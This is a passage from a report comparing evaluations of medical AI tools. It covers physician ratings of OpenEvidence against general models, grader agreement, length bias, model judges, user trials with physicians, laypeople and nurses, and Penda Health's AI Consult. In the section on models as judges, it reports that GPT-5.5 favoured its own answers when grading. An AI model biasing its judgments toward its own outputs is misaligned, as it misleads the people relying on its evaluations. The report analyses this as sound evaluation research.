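The source of the questions is a more obvious possible explanation, since each kind of system did better on the questions clinicians had chosen to ask it. Clinicians do take different questions to different kinds of system. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician who works on AI in medical education, says he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

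Feng and colleagues could partly test this explanation because their physicians also compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions, which did not come from OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence still led, with a win difference of 14.1% on accuracy (95% confidence interval 3.3% to 25.3%) and 24.7% on clinical utility. Its accuracy lead was smaller than on its own users' questions, so familiar questions may have helped it but do not account for the whole lead.

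This result also conflicts with the HealthBench scores in *Nature Medicine*, where OpenEvidence trailed every general model by at least 14 points. Both teams drew on the same benchmark, so the difference probably comes from the grading or the answers. In *Nature Medicine*, three models graded the answers against HealthBench's rubrics, which reward qualities such as plain language for patients. OpenEvidence would lose points there because it writes for clinicians. The *Nature Medicine* team also collected OpenEvidence's answers in September 2025, five months before it collected the general models' answers.

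The studies rated answers on different qualities, which may explain part of the conflict. In the *Nature Medicine* study, OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, scoring 2.84, and the team concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. If its overall score of 3.24 is a simple average of the four qualities, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three. Real-POCQi did not ask about clarity, but it did ask about source quality and verifiability, which suit a tool that looks up documents. But OpenEvidence also led on accuracy and completeness in Real-POCQi, so the choice of qualities does not fully explain the conflict either.

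The graders' habits seem to have had a modest effect. OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy was 33.8% among physicians with an OpenEvidence account and 22.6% among those without one. Who chose to take part could also have affected the result. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and the 1.2% who completed the evaluation may have been unusually interested in AI or unusually willing to spend time on it.

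Neither study can test the effect of the rating format or of matching graders to specialties, because neither team varied them. A conclusive experiment would take questions from both studies, collect the answers on the same day, and randomly assign physicians to rate answers one at a time or to compare them. Feng and colleagues have published their questions, answers and ratings. The *Nature Medicine* team has released its rubric but only some sample questions.

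### The disputed interests

Spichak reports that OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the study and accused its authors of an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company says they had asked for access to OpenEvidence to power their own competing medical AI, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, said the team had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal and institution required, and stood by the results. As TechTarget notes, the paper suggests that hospitals develop their own models, so the allegation would be relevant if true.

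OpenEvidence also complained that the general models had probably seen the public benchmarks in training. That is a fair objection to the exam and HealthBench scores, but it does not apply to the 100 hospital questions, which were never public.

OpenEvidence had a larger role in the study that favoured it. It helped plan the data collection, sent out the survey and paid the physicians who responded. None of the authors works for the company, but two of them, Vishal Patel and Anupam Jena, wrote the *JAMA* study of its usage data with three OpenEvidence employees. The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance, and the statistician who carried it out did not know which system was which. These steps reduce the risk of bias in the analysis, but the sample of questions or physicians could still have favoured the company.

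### Accuracy and utility come apart

Real-POCQi asked physicians which answer was more accurate and, separately, which was more useful for providing good care. Claude Opus 4.8 had a win difference of −1.5% on accuracy, which is indistinguishable from zero, but −13.7% on clinical utility. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost level with Claude on accuracy and 17 points ahead on utility. A hospital comparing the two models on accuracy alone would have seen no reason to prefer either.

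Feng and colleagues did not test whether the 12.2-point gap between Claude's two results could be due to chance. However, the gap was similar among the physicians who saw citations (12.6 points) and on the HealthBench questions (13.6 points). These are different sets of comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain all three gaps.

The data do not show what made Claude's answers less useful. Length is unlikely to be the reason, since Claude's answers were about as long as Gemini's. Physicians also rated Claude's sources as weaker and its answers as harder to verify, and both would matter to someone who has to act on the advice. The utility judgments measure perceived usefulness, because the physicians were not treating the patients and made no decisions.

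Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, found a similar split using absolute ratings. Ten specialists each summarized the research on one clinical question. Three older models summarized the research on the same questions, using a system that searched the medical literature. Without knowing who had written each summary, each specialist then graded all four summaries for each of five questions that other specialists had answered.

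The graders scored correctness, completeness and conciseness by starting at 10 and taking off a point for each flaw. They gave usefulness an overall rating from 1 to 10.

| | Correctness | Completeness | Conciseness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 9.14 | 8.86 | 9.52 | 8.14 |
| Claude Sonnet | 9.12 | 8.40 | 9.52 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.76 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 8.48 | 6.12 |

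Llama's summaries scored higher than GPT-4o's on correctness but lower on usefulness. The four kinds of summary ranked in the same order for usefulness as for completeness, and in nearly the same order for conciseness, where the specialists and Sonnet tied. With only four kinds, this pattern is suggestive at best, but it fits the graders' comments, which praised good references, details such as doses, and signs of clinical experience.

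Sonnet's summaries scored almost the same as the specialists' on correctness and the same on conciseness, but 0.80 points lower on usefulness (p = 0.057). Part of that difference may be a preference for human work, since the graders picked out the specialist's summary 64% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Lozano and colleagues did not report whether graders who guessed wrong also found the specialists' summaries more useful.

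### How far graders agree

In Real-POCQi, two physicians who compared the same pair of answers agreed between 74.1% and 76.9% of the time, depending on which quality they were judging. Feng and colleagues counted two verdicts as agreeing if they were within one step on the five-step scale, so "About equal" agrees with "A is somewhat better". This standard is lenient. Two people who chose at random among the three middle options would agree 78% of the time, which is more often than the physicians did.

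Weighted kappa is a better guide. Like ordinary kappa, it corrects for chance, but it also treats a large disagreement as worse than a small one. In the version that Feng and colleagues used, the penalty is the square of the distance between two verdicts:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared distance observed / average squared distance expected by chance)

Weighted kappa between two physicians' verdicts was 0.23 to 0.38 for accuracy, utility, source quality and completeness, which means the squared distance between the verdicts was 62% to 77% of what chance would produce. Kappa for verifiability was only 0.09. One likely reason is that most graders saw no citations and had to guess how easy an answer would be to check.

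Agreement was no better in the *Nature Medicine* study. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle several raters, was between 0.10 and 0.20. The team noted that 89% to 95% of ratings were within one point of each other. But the average scores were above 3 on a scale with a maximum of 4, so most ratings must have been 3 or 4, and any two of those are within one point.

The team also reported high agreement on whether an answer was harmful, with an adjusted kappa of 0.86. That adjustment assumes chance would produce 50% agreement, so 0.86 corresponds to raw agreement of 93%. Two physicians who each flagged 4% of answers at random would agree 92% of the time, because both would leave most answers unflagged. The adjusted kappa is therefore weak evidence that the physicians flagged the same answers.

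The 12 physicians disagreed a lot about individual answers, but they all ranked the general models above the clinical tools. This could happen because each physician rated about 25 answers from each system, and random differences largely cancel out when that many ratings are averaged. Graders who often disagree can therefore still show which system is better on average. They are much less reliable at judging whether a particular answer is good, which is what a clinician reading it needs to know.

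Some disagreement about usefulness is legitimate, since an answer can help one physician and tell another nothing new. Averaging their ratings would hide this difference by giving the answer a middling score. But physicians in Real-POCQi also disagreed about accuracy, and whether a statement is true does not depend on who reads it. At least some of the disagreement must come from haste, gaps in knowledge or different readings of the question. Physicians took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and give five verdicts.

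### Longer answers tend to win

Every system in Real-POCQi did better when its answer was the longer of the two:

| Win difference | Accuracy, longer answer | Accuracy, shorter answer | Utility, longer answer | Utility, shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 35.9% | 17.2% | 43.6% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | −25.5% | 9.1% | −20.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.1% | −20.9% | −3.7% | −34.8% |
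| GPT-5.5 | 2.1% | −23.2% | 10.4% | −22.7% |

OpenEvidence led even when its answer was shorter, so length does not explain its overall win. Length may explain much of GPT-5.5's last place, because GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. In the few comparisons where its answer was longer, its win difference on utility was positive, but the confidence interval (−12.2% to 32.9%) includes zero.

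The lengths were not randomly assigned, so these figures do not show that extra words cause an answer to win. Longer answers may contain more of what a physician needs, or graders may take thoroughness as a sign of accuracy. The association was strongest for completeness, where extra content should help. It is harder to justify for accuracy, since each added statement could be wrong.

The *Nature Medicine* reviewers suggested making all answers the same length. The team declined because length and layout are part of what a clinician gets from a tool, and a wordy system should lose points on clarity. That reasoning works only if graders mind reading long answers, and a physician filling in a paid survey has less reason to mind than one with a patient waiting.

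### Models as judges of usefulness

Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the comparisons. Each model received the same questions and answers as the physicians, with the names of the systems removed. The models' rankings generally had the same system in first place as the physicians' rankings but ordered the others differently.

The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of systems. It is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four systems form six pairs, so the five qualities give 30 pairs to check. The average tau for each judge converts into a count of how many pairs it ordered as the physicians did:

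| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| All three models as a panel | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

Random rankings would match on about 15. Some mismatches are unimportant, because physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so a judge could easily reverse their order. GPT-5.5 made more serious errors as a judge. It favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and utility, although physicians ranked them last on both.

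The panel did worse than either Gemini or Claude alone, so combining several models does not necessarily cancel their biases. This is a reason to be cautious about the HealthBench scores in *Nature Medicine*, where the three models on the judging panel were also the three general models being tested. After a reviewer raised the problem, the team agreed that the physicians' ratings should be its main evidence.

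The model judges also gave more extreme verdicts than the physicians, which Feng and colleagues describe as overconfidence. In their prompt, they told the models to use the full scale and to call a tie only when two answers were truly indistinguishable, which may partly explain the extreme verdicts. The models also ran with minimal reasoning, so a more careful setup might do better.

### Why matching a list is easier

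Model judges did much better in NOHARM, where specialists had already rated the actions that an answer might recommend. Wu and colleagues checked their judge against 1,410 labels from three physicians. Each label recorded whether an answer fully recommended, partly recommended or did not mention one listed action. Agreement between the judge and the physicians (weighted kappa 0.80) was similar to agreement among the physicians (kappa 0.78).

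One Gemini model does the matching, and another reviews the result. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, kappa was 0.82. Judge models from Anthropic and Google also gave OpenAI's models the highest ratings, which suggests that self-preference had little influence on the scores.

These kappas are not directly comparable with those from Real-POCQi, because the scales and weights differ. But the tasks also differ in ways that would make matching easier than comparing usefulness. A judge can decide whether an answer recommends a test of iron levels just by reading the answer, because three physicians have already considered whether this patient needs the test and how much harm omitting it could do. To decide which of two answers is more useful, a judge has to weigh need and harm itself, along with the order of the points, the effort of reading them and what the physician probably knows already.

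Checking the judge is also easier when people agree. If physicians often disagree about which answer is more useful, researchers have no firm standard for testing a judge, and a low score may reflect the physicians' inconsistency as much as the judge's mistakes. Researchers can collect more verdicts on each pair of answers and compare the judge with the majority, but this is expensive. Real-POCQi averaged only 1.9 comparisons per question.

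Breaking a judgment into smaller parts seems to help human graders too. Becker's Hospital Review's *Google launches LLM evaluation tool for health data* describes a rubric that Google tested on questions about diabetes, heart disease and obesity. Graders using the rubric agreed with each other more often than with rating scales and needed less than half the time. They also noticed more reliably when a model had answered without important facts about the patient. An automated version was only 77% accurate.

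A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still miss what matters if the rubric measures the wrong thing. In IatroBench, the two models that Gringras used as graders gave very different verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6, which worked from the list of critical actions, found an omission in 551 answers that both models had scored. Gemini 3 Flash, which used a rubric that counts a referral to an available service as a way forward, found none in 477 of them (86.6%). Kappa for the two sets of scores was 0.014, meaning that they agreed almost exactly as often as expected by chance.

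Gemini followed its instructions. Two physicians who scored 100 answers with the same rubric agreed with Gemini at weighted kappas of 0.57 and 0.75, and with each other at 0.58. Gringras therefore blames the rubric, because it lets an answer with such a referral score no worse than 1 out of 4 for omission, even if the answer withholds advice. Anyone who thinks a referral is enough for these patients could reasonably prefer Gemini's scores. But a hospital that tested Gemini only against physicians using the same rubric would find it reliable, and would not learn that most of the answers Gemini passed had left out at least one of the listed critical actions.

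## Controlled studies of professionals working with AI

In a user study, people carry out a task with or without an AI system, and researchers score their decisions. The scores therefore reflect things that can't be seen in the AI's answers, such as advice the user skipped or a symptom the user forgot to mention. The physicians who graded answers from OpenEvidence and its rivals, by contrast, never had to act on them.

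### Three scores and two differences

In the basic design, participants do the same kind of task with and without the AI, and chance decides who gets it for which task. Interpreting the result takes three scores on one scale: the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI. They give two differences:

gain from assistance = person with AI − person alone

shortfall = AI alone − person with AI

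Suppose physicians score 50 by themselves, the AI scores 70 alone, and physicians with the AI score 58. The gain over unaided physicians is 8 points, and the shortfall from the AI's own score is 12. Together these always equal the AI's lead over unaided physicians, here 20 points, so the physicians got 40% of the improvement they could have had by copying the AI's answers. A negative shortfall would mean that physicians with the AI outscored the AI alone, which can happen only if they add knowledge missing from its answers or catch some of its mistakes. Without the AI's own score, a small gain could mean either that the model was weak or that physicians made poor use of a strong one.

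Uptake is the share of an answer's advice that the user includes in the decision. It helps to explain a shortfall but is easy to misread. If an answer recommends ten actions and a physician's plan includes seven of them, uptake is 70%. But if she had already decided on four of the seven, the answer contributed at most three. High uptake is also undesirable when the advice is bad, so the value formula has separate switching rates for right and wrong answers.

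When every participant works under every condition, differences in skill largely cancel out and the study needs fewer people. Participants would remember a case they had already treated, so they get a new one each time, and researchers rotate which case goes with which condition. Habits can also carry over between conditions. A physician who has just read a thorough AI plan may write a fuller plan for the next case when working without AI, which makes the AI's contribution look smaller. Keeping each participant in a single condition avoids this but requires a larger sample.

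Participants working without AI need a realistic alternative. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial, the control group could use any book or website but no language models, and a coordinator recorded what they consulted. The students knew which group they were in, because researchers cannot conceal whether a participant is using a chatbot. Participants who expect the AI to help may put in more or less effort when they have it. Researchers can still keep graders from knowing which participants used AI.

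### Assigned use and actual use

Some people who get access to an AI tool never open it, and leaving them out of the analysis can make a useless tool look helpful. Suppose a tool has no effect, and half of all physicians are careful and score 70 with or without it, while the other half are hurried and score 50. Researchers give the tool to 100 physicians and withhold it from another 100, with the same mix in both groups, and only the careful ones open it. If the researchers leave out those who never opened it, the tool group averages 70 and the control group averages 60.

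If the researchers compare the groups as assigned, both average 60, which correctly shows no effect. If they compare by actual use, the 50 users average 70 and the 150 non-users average 56.7. A useless tool then appears to add 13.3 points, because grouping people by what they chose to do undoes the balance that random assignment created.

A drawback of comparing assigned groups is that it measures the effect of access to the tool rather than the effect of using it. If access raises the average score by 3 points and 60% of physicians use the tool, the average gain among users is 5 points (3 / 0.6), assuming access has no effect on those who don't use it. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool may care more about the 3-point gain, since some of its own staff won't use the tool either.

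### Generalist physicians with GPT-5.4

Wu and colleagues ran such a study on the 100 original NOHARM cases, which are questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists. They recruited attending physicians, who have finished their training, through social media and academic mailing lists. The analysis covers 101 of the 105 who enrolled. It excludes two who did not finish and two who spent less than one minute or more than 28 minutes on each case. Including all four did not change the conclusions. About half of the 101 worked at academic medical centers, and 82 used AI at least sometimes.

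Each physician wrote plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions. With conventional resources, they could search the internet and consult clinical references but not use AI tools. In the AI-assisted condition, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, a leading model when the trial took place in April 2026. In the last condition, they could use any resources, including commercial AI products for clinicians. The physicians wrote 606 plans, 202 per condition, and the model judge scored them against the same expert-rated actions that NOHARM uses for AI systems.

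Physicians scored higher when assigned GPT-5.4 or a free choice of tools than when assigned conventional resources. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05 after correction for two comparisons), though Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. The statistical model allowed for differences between physicians and between cases, so an easy case or a strong physician could not produce the result alone.

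GPT-5.4 was available for 404 of the plans, and physicians sent it at least one message for 222 of them (55%). Of the physicians, 72 messaged it and 29 never did, although some of those 29 may have used another AI tool when they had the choice. The gap was larger (p < 0.001) when the researchers compared plans by whether the physician had used AI. They treat this comparison as exploratory. Diligent physicians may have used AI more often, which would exaggerate its benefit, or physicians may have used it mainly for hard cases, which would hide some of the benefit.

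When physicians could choose their tools, only some tools were associated with better plans. This is weak evidence about which tool to buy, because physicians often used several on the same case and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

Physicians in the control group could not use AI, although most of the physicians in the trial already used it at least sometimes and many might otherwise have done so. The trial therefore measures what AI adds to search engines and reference works. A hospital whose staff already consult a chatbot should expect a smaller improvement from providing one.

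### Advice that physicians left out

Physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but still below leading models working alone on the same cases. The models had received nearly the same instructions as the physicians, so a difference in instructions does not explain the gap.

Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring. NOHARM's judge is strict about actions that a plan only implies, and a physician who always arranges follow-up may not think to type it. The lists of actions, which began as model suggestions, may also suit models better than physicians. With assistance, physicians may have scored higher partly because they copied routine actions from GPT-5.4's answer that they would have taken anyway.

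When physicians used GPT-5.4, they sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case, with a range of one to nine. Those who sent more messages did not write better plans (the correlation was −0.08, indistinguishable from zero). Follow-up questions may still have helped, because physicians may have asked more of them when a case was difficult.

Wu and colleagues compared the 222 conversations with the plans that followed and found that physicians had left out many appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4. Physicians also recommended appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had not mentioned. The transcripts do not show why advice went unused. A physician may have missed it, disagreed with it, found it too obvious to write down or considered it someone else's job. The reason matters because a shorter answer might help a physician who missed the advice but would not help one who disagreed with it.

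The researchers estimated the value of the unused advice by adding every recommendation from GPT-5.4 to the plan of the physician who had received it and scoring the result. The combined plans scored higher than both the physicians' own plans and GPT-5.4's advice in those conversations.

For example, suppose a case has appropriate actions with NOHARM weights of 24, 8, 8 and 1. The physician recommends the first two. GPT-5.4 recommends the first, third and fourth, plus one mildly inappropriate action with a weight of 1. Each has a weighted F1 score of 0.88. Their combined recommendations include every appropriate action and only one mildly inappropriate one, so the score rises to 0.99.

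These combined plans are hypothetical, and no physician achieved their scores. The calculation assumes that a physician accepts everything the AI recommends and keeps all her own ideas, but real users who adopt more of an AI's advice may also drop good ideas that the AI did not mention. Some combined plans would also contradict themselves. If a physician recommends continuing a drug and the AI recommends stopping it, the combined plan includes both. The F1 score's bias towards long lists also raises the combined plans' scores. The result is good evidence that physicians and GPT-5.4 missed different things, but it is not evidence that any interface or training would get physicians to combine the AI's ideas with their own.

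It is also not a strict upper limit, although Wu and colleagues call it a theoretical ceiling, because a physician who took only the good advice would score higher.

Two studies cited in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals using AI scored lower than the AI did by itself. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, physicians with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than physicians without one.

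### Members of the public with a chatbot

In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean and colleagues studied 1,298 adults in the UK. The participants were not professionals, but their recorded conversations show in more detail than the physician trial where good advice gets lost.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge. They then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave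 600 responses.

When the researchers gave them the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right course of action, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Relevant condition, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition, named by the model while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

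Participants with a chatbot chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). These figures imply that the control group named a relevant condition in at most about 48% of cases.

The table shows roughly where the advice was lost. Success at naming a relevant condition fell 26 points, from 94.9% to an average of 68.6%, when participants supplied the description. It fell at least another 34 points between the model's replies and the participants' final answers. So more than half of the loss came after the model had named a relevant condition, and participants included such a condition in their final answers in at most about half of the conversations where the model had named one.

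Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely to examine the loss of information at the start. In 16 of them, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant supplied more symptoms later. Small differences in wording also affected the replies. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but one model reply correctly recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

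Participants also had trouble choosing among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were barely more accurate than the models' suggestions. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* reports that people did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis when they summed up. A clinician should be better at knowing which symptoms to report and recognizing which suggestion fits the patient. The size of the shortfall in this trial therefore does not carry over to professionals, even if they can also omit symptoms or miss a correct suggestion.

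Tests without human participants did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the scenario. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios. A developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated users would have overestimated how well it helped people and might have fixed the wrong problems.

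The scenarios also limit the conclusions. Participants were not ill or frightened, and most of the conditions were common enough that a search engine could help. A chatbot might have a larger advantage for rare diseases.

The models tested are also old. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, and an OpenAI spokesperson told The Star (*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, 2026) that current models are significantly better at health questions and far less likely to make common mistakes. The answers have probably improved, but people using them may not make better decisions, because the 2024 models already named a relevant condition nearly every time when they had the whole scenario. Newer models could still help by asking about symptoms the user left out and by putting the most likely explanation first.

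Tests of newer models without users cannot settle this, but they show that how a person presents a problem still matters. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six recent models on 60 cases in several formats. Overall accuracy varied little, from 78.7% to 84.4%. On the four clear emergencies, however, the share of answers that underrated the urgency ranged from 16.7% to 50.0% depending on the format. When a naturally worded message gave few details, the errors shifted towards underestimating the danger.

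*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the closest trial to a repeat with newer models and real users. Veeva's version describes the design, in which participants first guess without help and then use either DeepSeek or a search engine. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's version gives an enrolment of 6,360 and a completion date of July 2025. The results would show whether the failure depended on the 2024 models, though the trial ended before developers released the current ones.

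### Nurses with right and wrong predictions

Both trials measured the average effect of an AI system. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, argue that an average can hide the cases that matter most. Their AI Frontiers article *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes their experiments, which appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*.

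*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases. They rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Every case included a display of vital signs and laboratory results. Participants worked under four conditions: with no AI, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and with both the prediction and the annotations.

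Participants saw an algorithm's predictions, not written answers, and could not ask follow-up questions. The experiment shows how people respond to a machine's conclusion, but they might respond differently to a language model's answer, because its reasoning could expose a mistake or make the mistake more convincing.

Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

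The percentages are relative to the gap between participants' concern for emergencies and their concern for other patients when working without AI, so a fall can exceed 100%. Suppose that without AI they rate their concern at 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8. A 100% fall closes it, and a 120% fall reverses it to −0.6, which means participants worry slightly more about the patients who are safe.

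The algorithm did badly on some cases that participants handled easily by themselves. On these cases, misleading predictions led participants to misjudge patients they would otherwise have judged correctly, even though the information they needed was on the screen. Annotations made little difference when a prediction was also present. Rayo said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Citations or supporting data beside an AI answer may therefore not protect users from a wrong conclusion.

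Morey, Rayo and Woods therefore recommend a method they call Joint Activity Testing, which uses test cases on which the AI does well, does poorly and fails, and reports the results separately. They object to a single average because it can hide the effect of misleading predictions. If the gain is 60% and the loss is 108%, the middle of each range, and one prediction in ten is badly misleading, the average effect is still a gain of 43% (0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108). Misleading predictions would have to make up 36% of cases before the average fell below zero. A hospital looking only at that average would approve the tool without seeing the loss in one case in ten.

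However, separate results are not enough to decide whether to adopt the tool. Researchers who deliberately include failures learn what happens when the AI is wrong but not how often it is wrong in practice. A hospital needs to know both, as well as how much harm each kind of mistake causes. A misleading prediction about a stable patient leads to unnecessary attention, but one about a deteriorating patient could be fatal. Choosing cases this way also requires knowing in advance where the AI fails, which is harder for a chatbot that answers any question than for an algorithm built for one task.

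Another limitation is that nearly all the participants were students, many with little clinical experience. The analysis accounted for differences in experience, and AI Frontiers argues that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. But the experiments included only 12 licensed nurses, so they provide little support for that claim about experienced staff. Students and new nurses also look after patients, however, and may be the most likely to consult an AI system.

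### Usefulness as users report it

Controlled studies are slow and expensive, so most organizations that try an AI tool ask users whether they like it. At a conference in November 2026, the publisher Elsevier reported on a pilot of ClinicalKey AI, a retrieval tool that can search a patient's chart along with the medical literature. According to Health Data Management's *Elsevier reports high usefulness ratings for AI that searches charts* (2026), about 56 clinicians at four sites had submitted more than 1,500 evaluations, and almost 98% of these rated the tool highly for usefulness.

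Elsevier's figures measure perceived usefulness. Health Data Management points out that they do not show whether patients did better, whether clinicians acted on the answers or how often the tool missed relevant information. Clinicians may value an answer because it is short or leads quickly to the right part of the chart. They may also like an answer based on an outdated medication list if they do not notice the problem. The clinicians rated correctness and trust too, but Elsevier gave a percentage only for usefulness.

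The number of evaluations makes the evidence look broader than it is. Clinicians averaged about 27 evaluations each, but a few enthusiasts could have supplied many of the total. Those who found the tool unhelpful would tend to use it less, and so rate it less often. When nearly every rating is high, the ratings also cannot be used to distinguish answers that changed a treatment from those that only saved a minute.

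McLaren Health Care's *Pilot of ClinicalKey AI in a Large Health Care System* (2025) describes an earlier trial of the tool that relied on monthly surveys of users' impressions. Such surveys can reveal problems like awkward logins or slow replies, which matter because clinicians won't use a tool they dislike. Asking about a specific decision would be more informative than asking about satisfaction. A hospital could ask clinicians what they had planned before reading the AI's answer, then check the chart to see what they ordered.

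In *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, 13 of 14 nurses said AI tools supported their clinical decisions, and one said the tools reduced diagnostic errors. The paper warns readers to treat such statements as perceptions, not as evidence that decisions improved.

People can be wrong about whether AI speeds up or slows down their work. AI Frontiers describes an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they had AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. METR published the result in July 2025, and coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may no longer exist. The misjudgment is more likely to persist, because users still can't see how long the same task would have taken without AI.

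Laypeople can also miss differences between answers that experts notice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions like those patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT best on accuracy, completeness and urgency, while the laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally. Laypeople found ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. Their ratings still contained some information, since they trusted Gemini's replies more when physicians considered them more accurate. Both groups were very small.

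Professionals can also underestimate how useful AI is. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, the physicians who never wrote to GPT-5.4 may have expected little from it, and a survey of users would not have included them. The researchers could have asked every physician to estimate, after each case, how much the AI had improved the plan, then compared the estimates with the measured gain. METR's experiment allowed the same comparison for time, and adding the question to a trial that already scores decisions would take very little extra work.

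## Field trials that follow answers to patients

A field trial tests an AI tool during ordinary work, so researchers can track both the decisions made with its advice and what then happens to patients. The fullest record of this kind comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and practice under supervision for another before they diagnose and prescribe without a physician. Since February 2024, Penda has offered these officers AI Consult, a tool in the electronic medical record that sends visit notes to an OpenAI model and returns advice.

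Researchers have measured AI Consult at every stage from the quality of its answers to the recovery of patients. Penda redesigned the tool along the way, however, so the findings on answers and the findings on outcomes belong to different versions:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | February 2024 | January 2025 |
| What starts it | The officer presses a button | It runs whenever the officer completes part of the record |
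| Form of the advice | A paragraph or more of text | A green, yellow or red mark with a short explanation |
| Studies | Uptake study, safety study | Quality-improvement study, randomized trial |

Both versions used GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken.

### Models and clinicians on written cases

Models can appear to outperform clinicians by a wide margin when no patient is involved. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 51 Kenyan doctors and five models to 507 questions that nurses had written about realistic cases. Family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The models scored higher on nine of 11 qualities. On avoiding omissions of critical information, the doctors averaged 2.58 and the models between 4.16 and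 4.68.

The doctors and the models had different tasks, which accounts for some of this gap. The doctors wrote by hand, as if advising a nurse who already knew the basics, and their median reply was 100 words. Each model was prompted to answer as a professor of primary healthcare, and their median reply lengths ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. More than half of the doctors had under a year of experience. The raters also agreed poorly, with weighted kappas between −0.10 and 0.55.

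Another disadvantage of long replies in a clinic is that officers more often want short ones. Version 1 of AI Consult let officers choose the kind of advice they received. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of requests were for a summary of no more than a paragraph, and only 15% were for the full consultation.

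### Good advice that changed little

Use of version 1 rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, according to Obong’o and colleagues. Officers rated 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs up.

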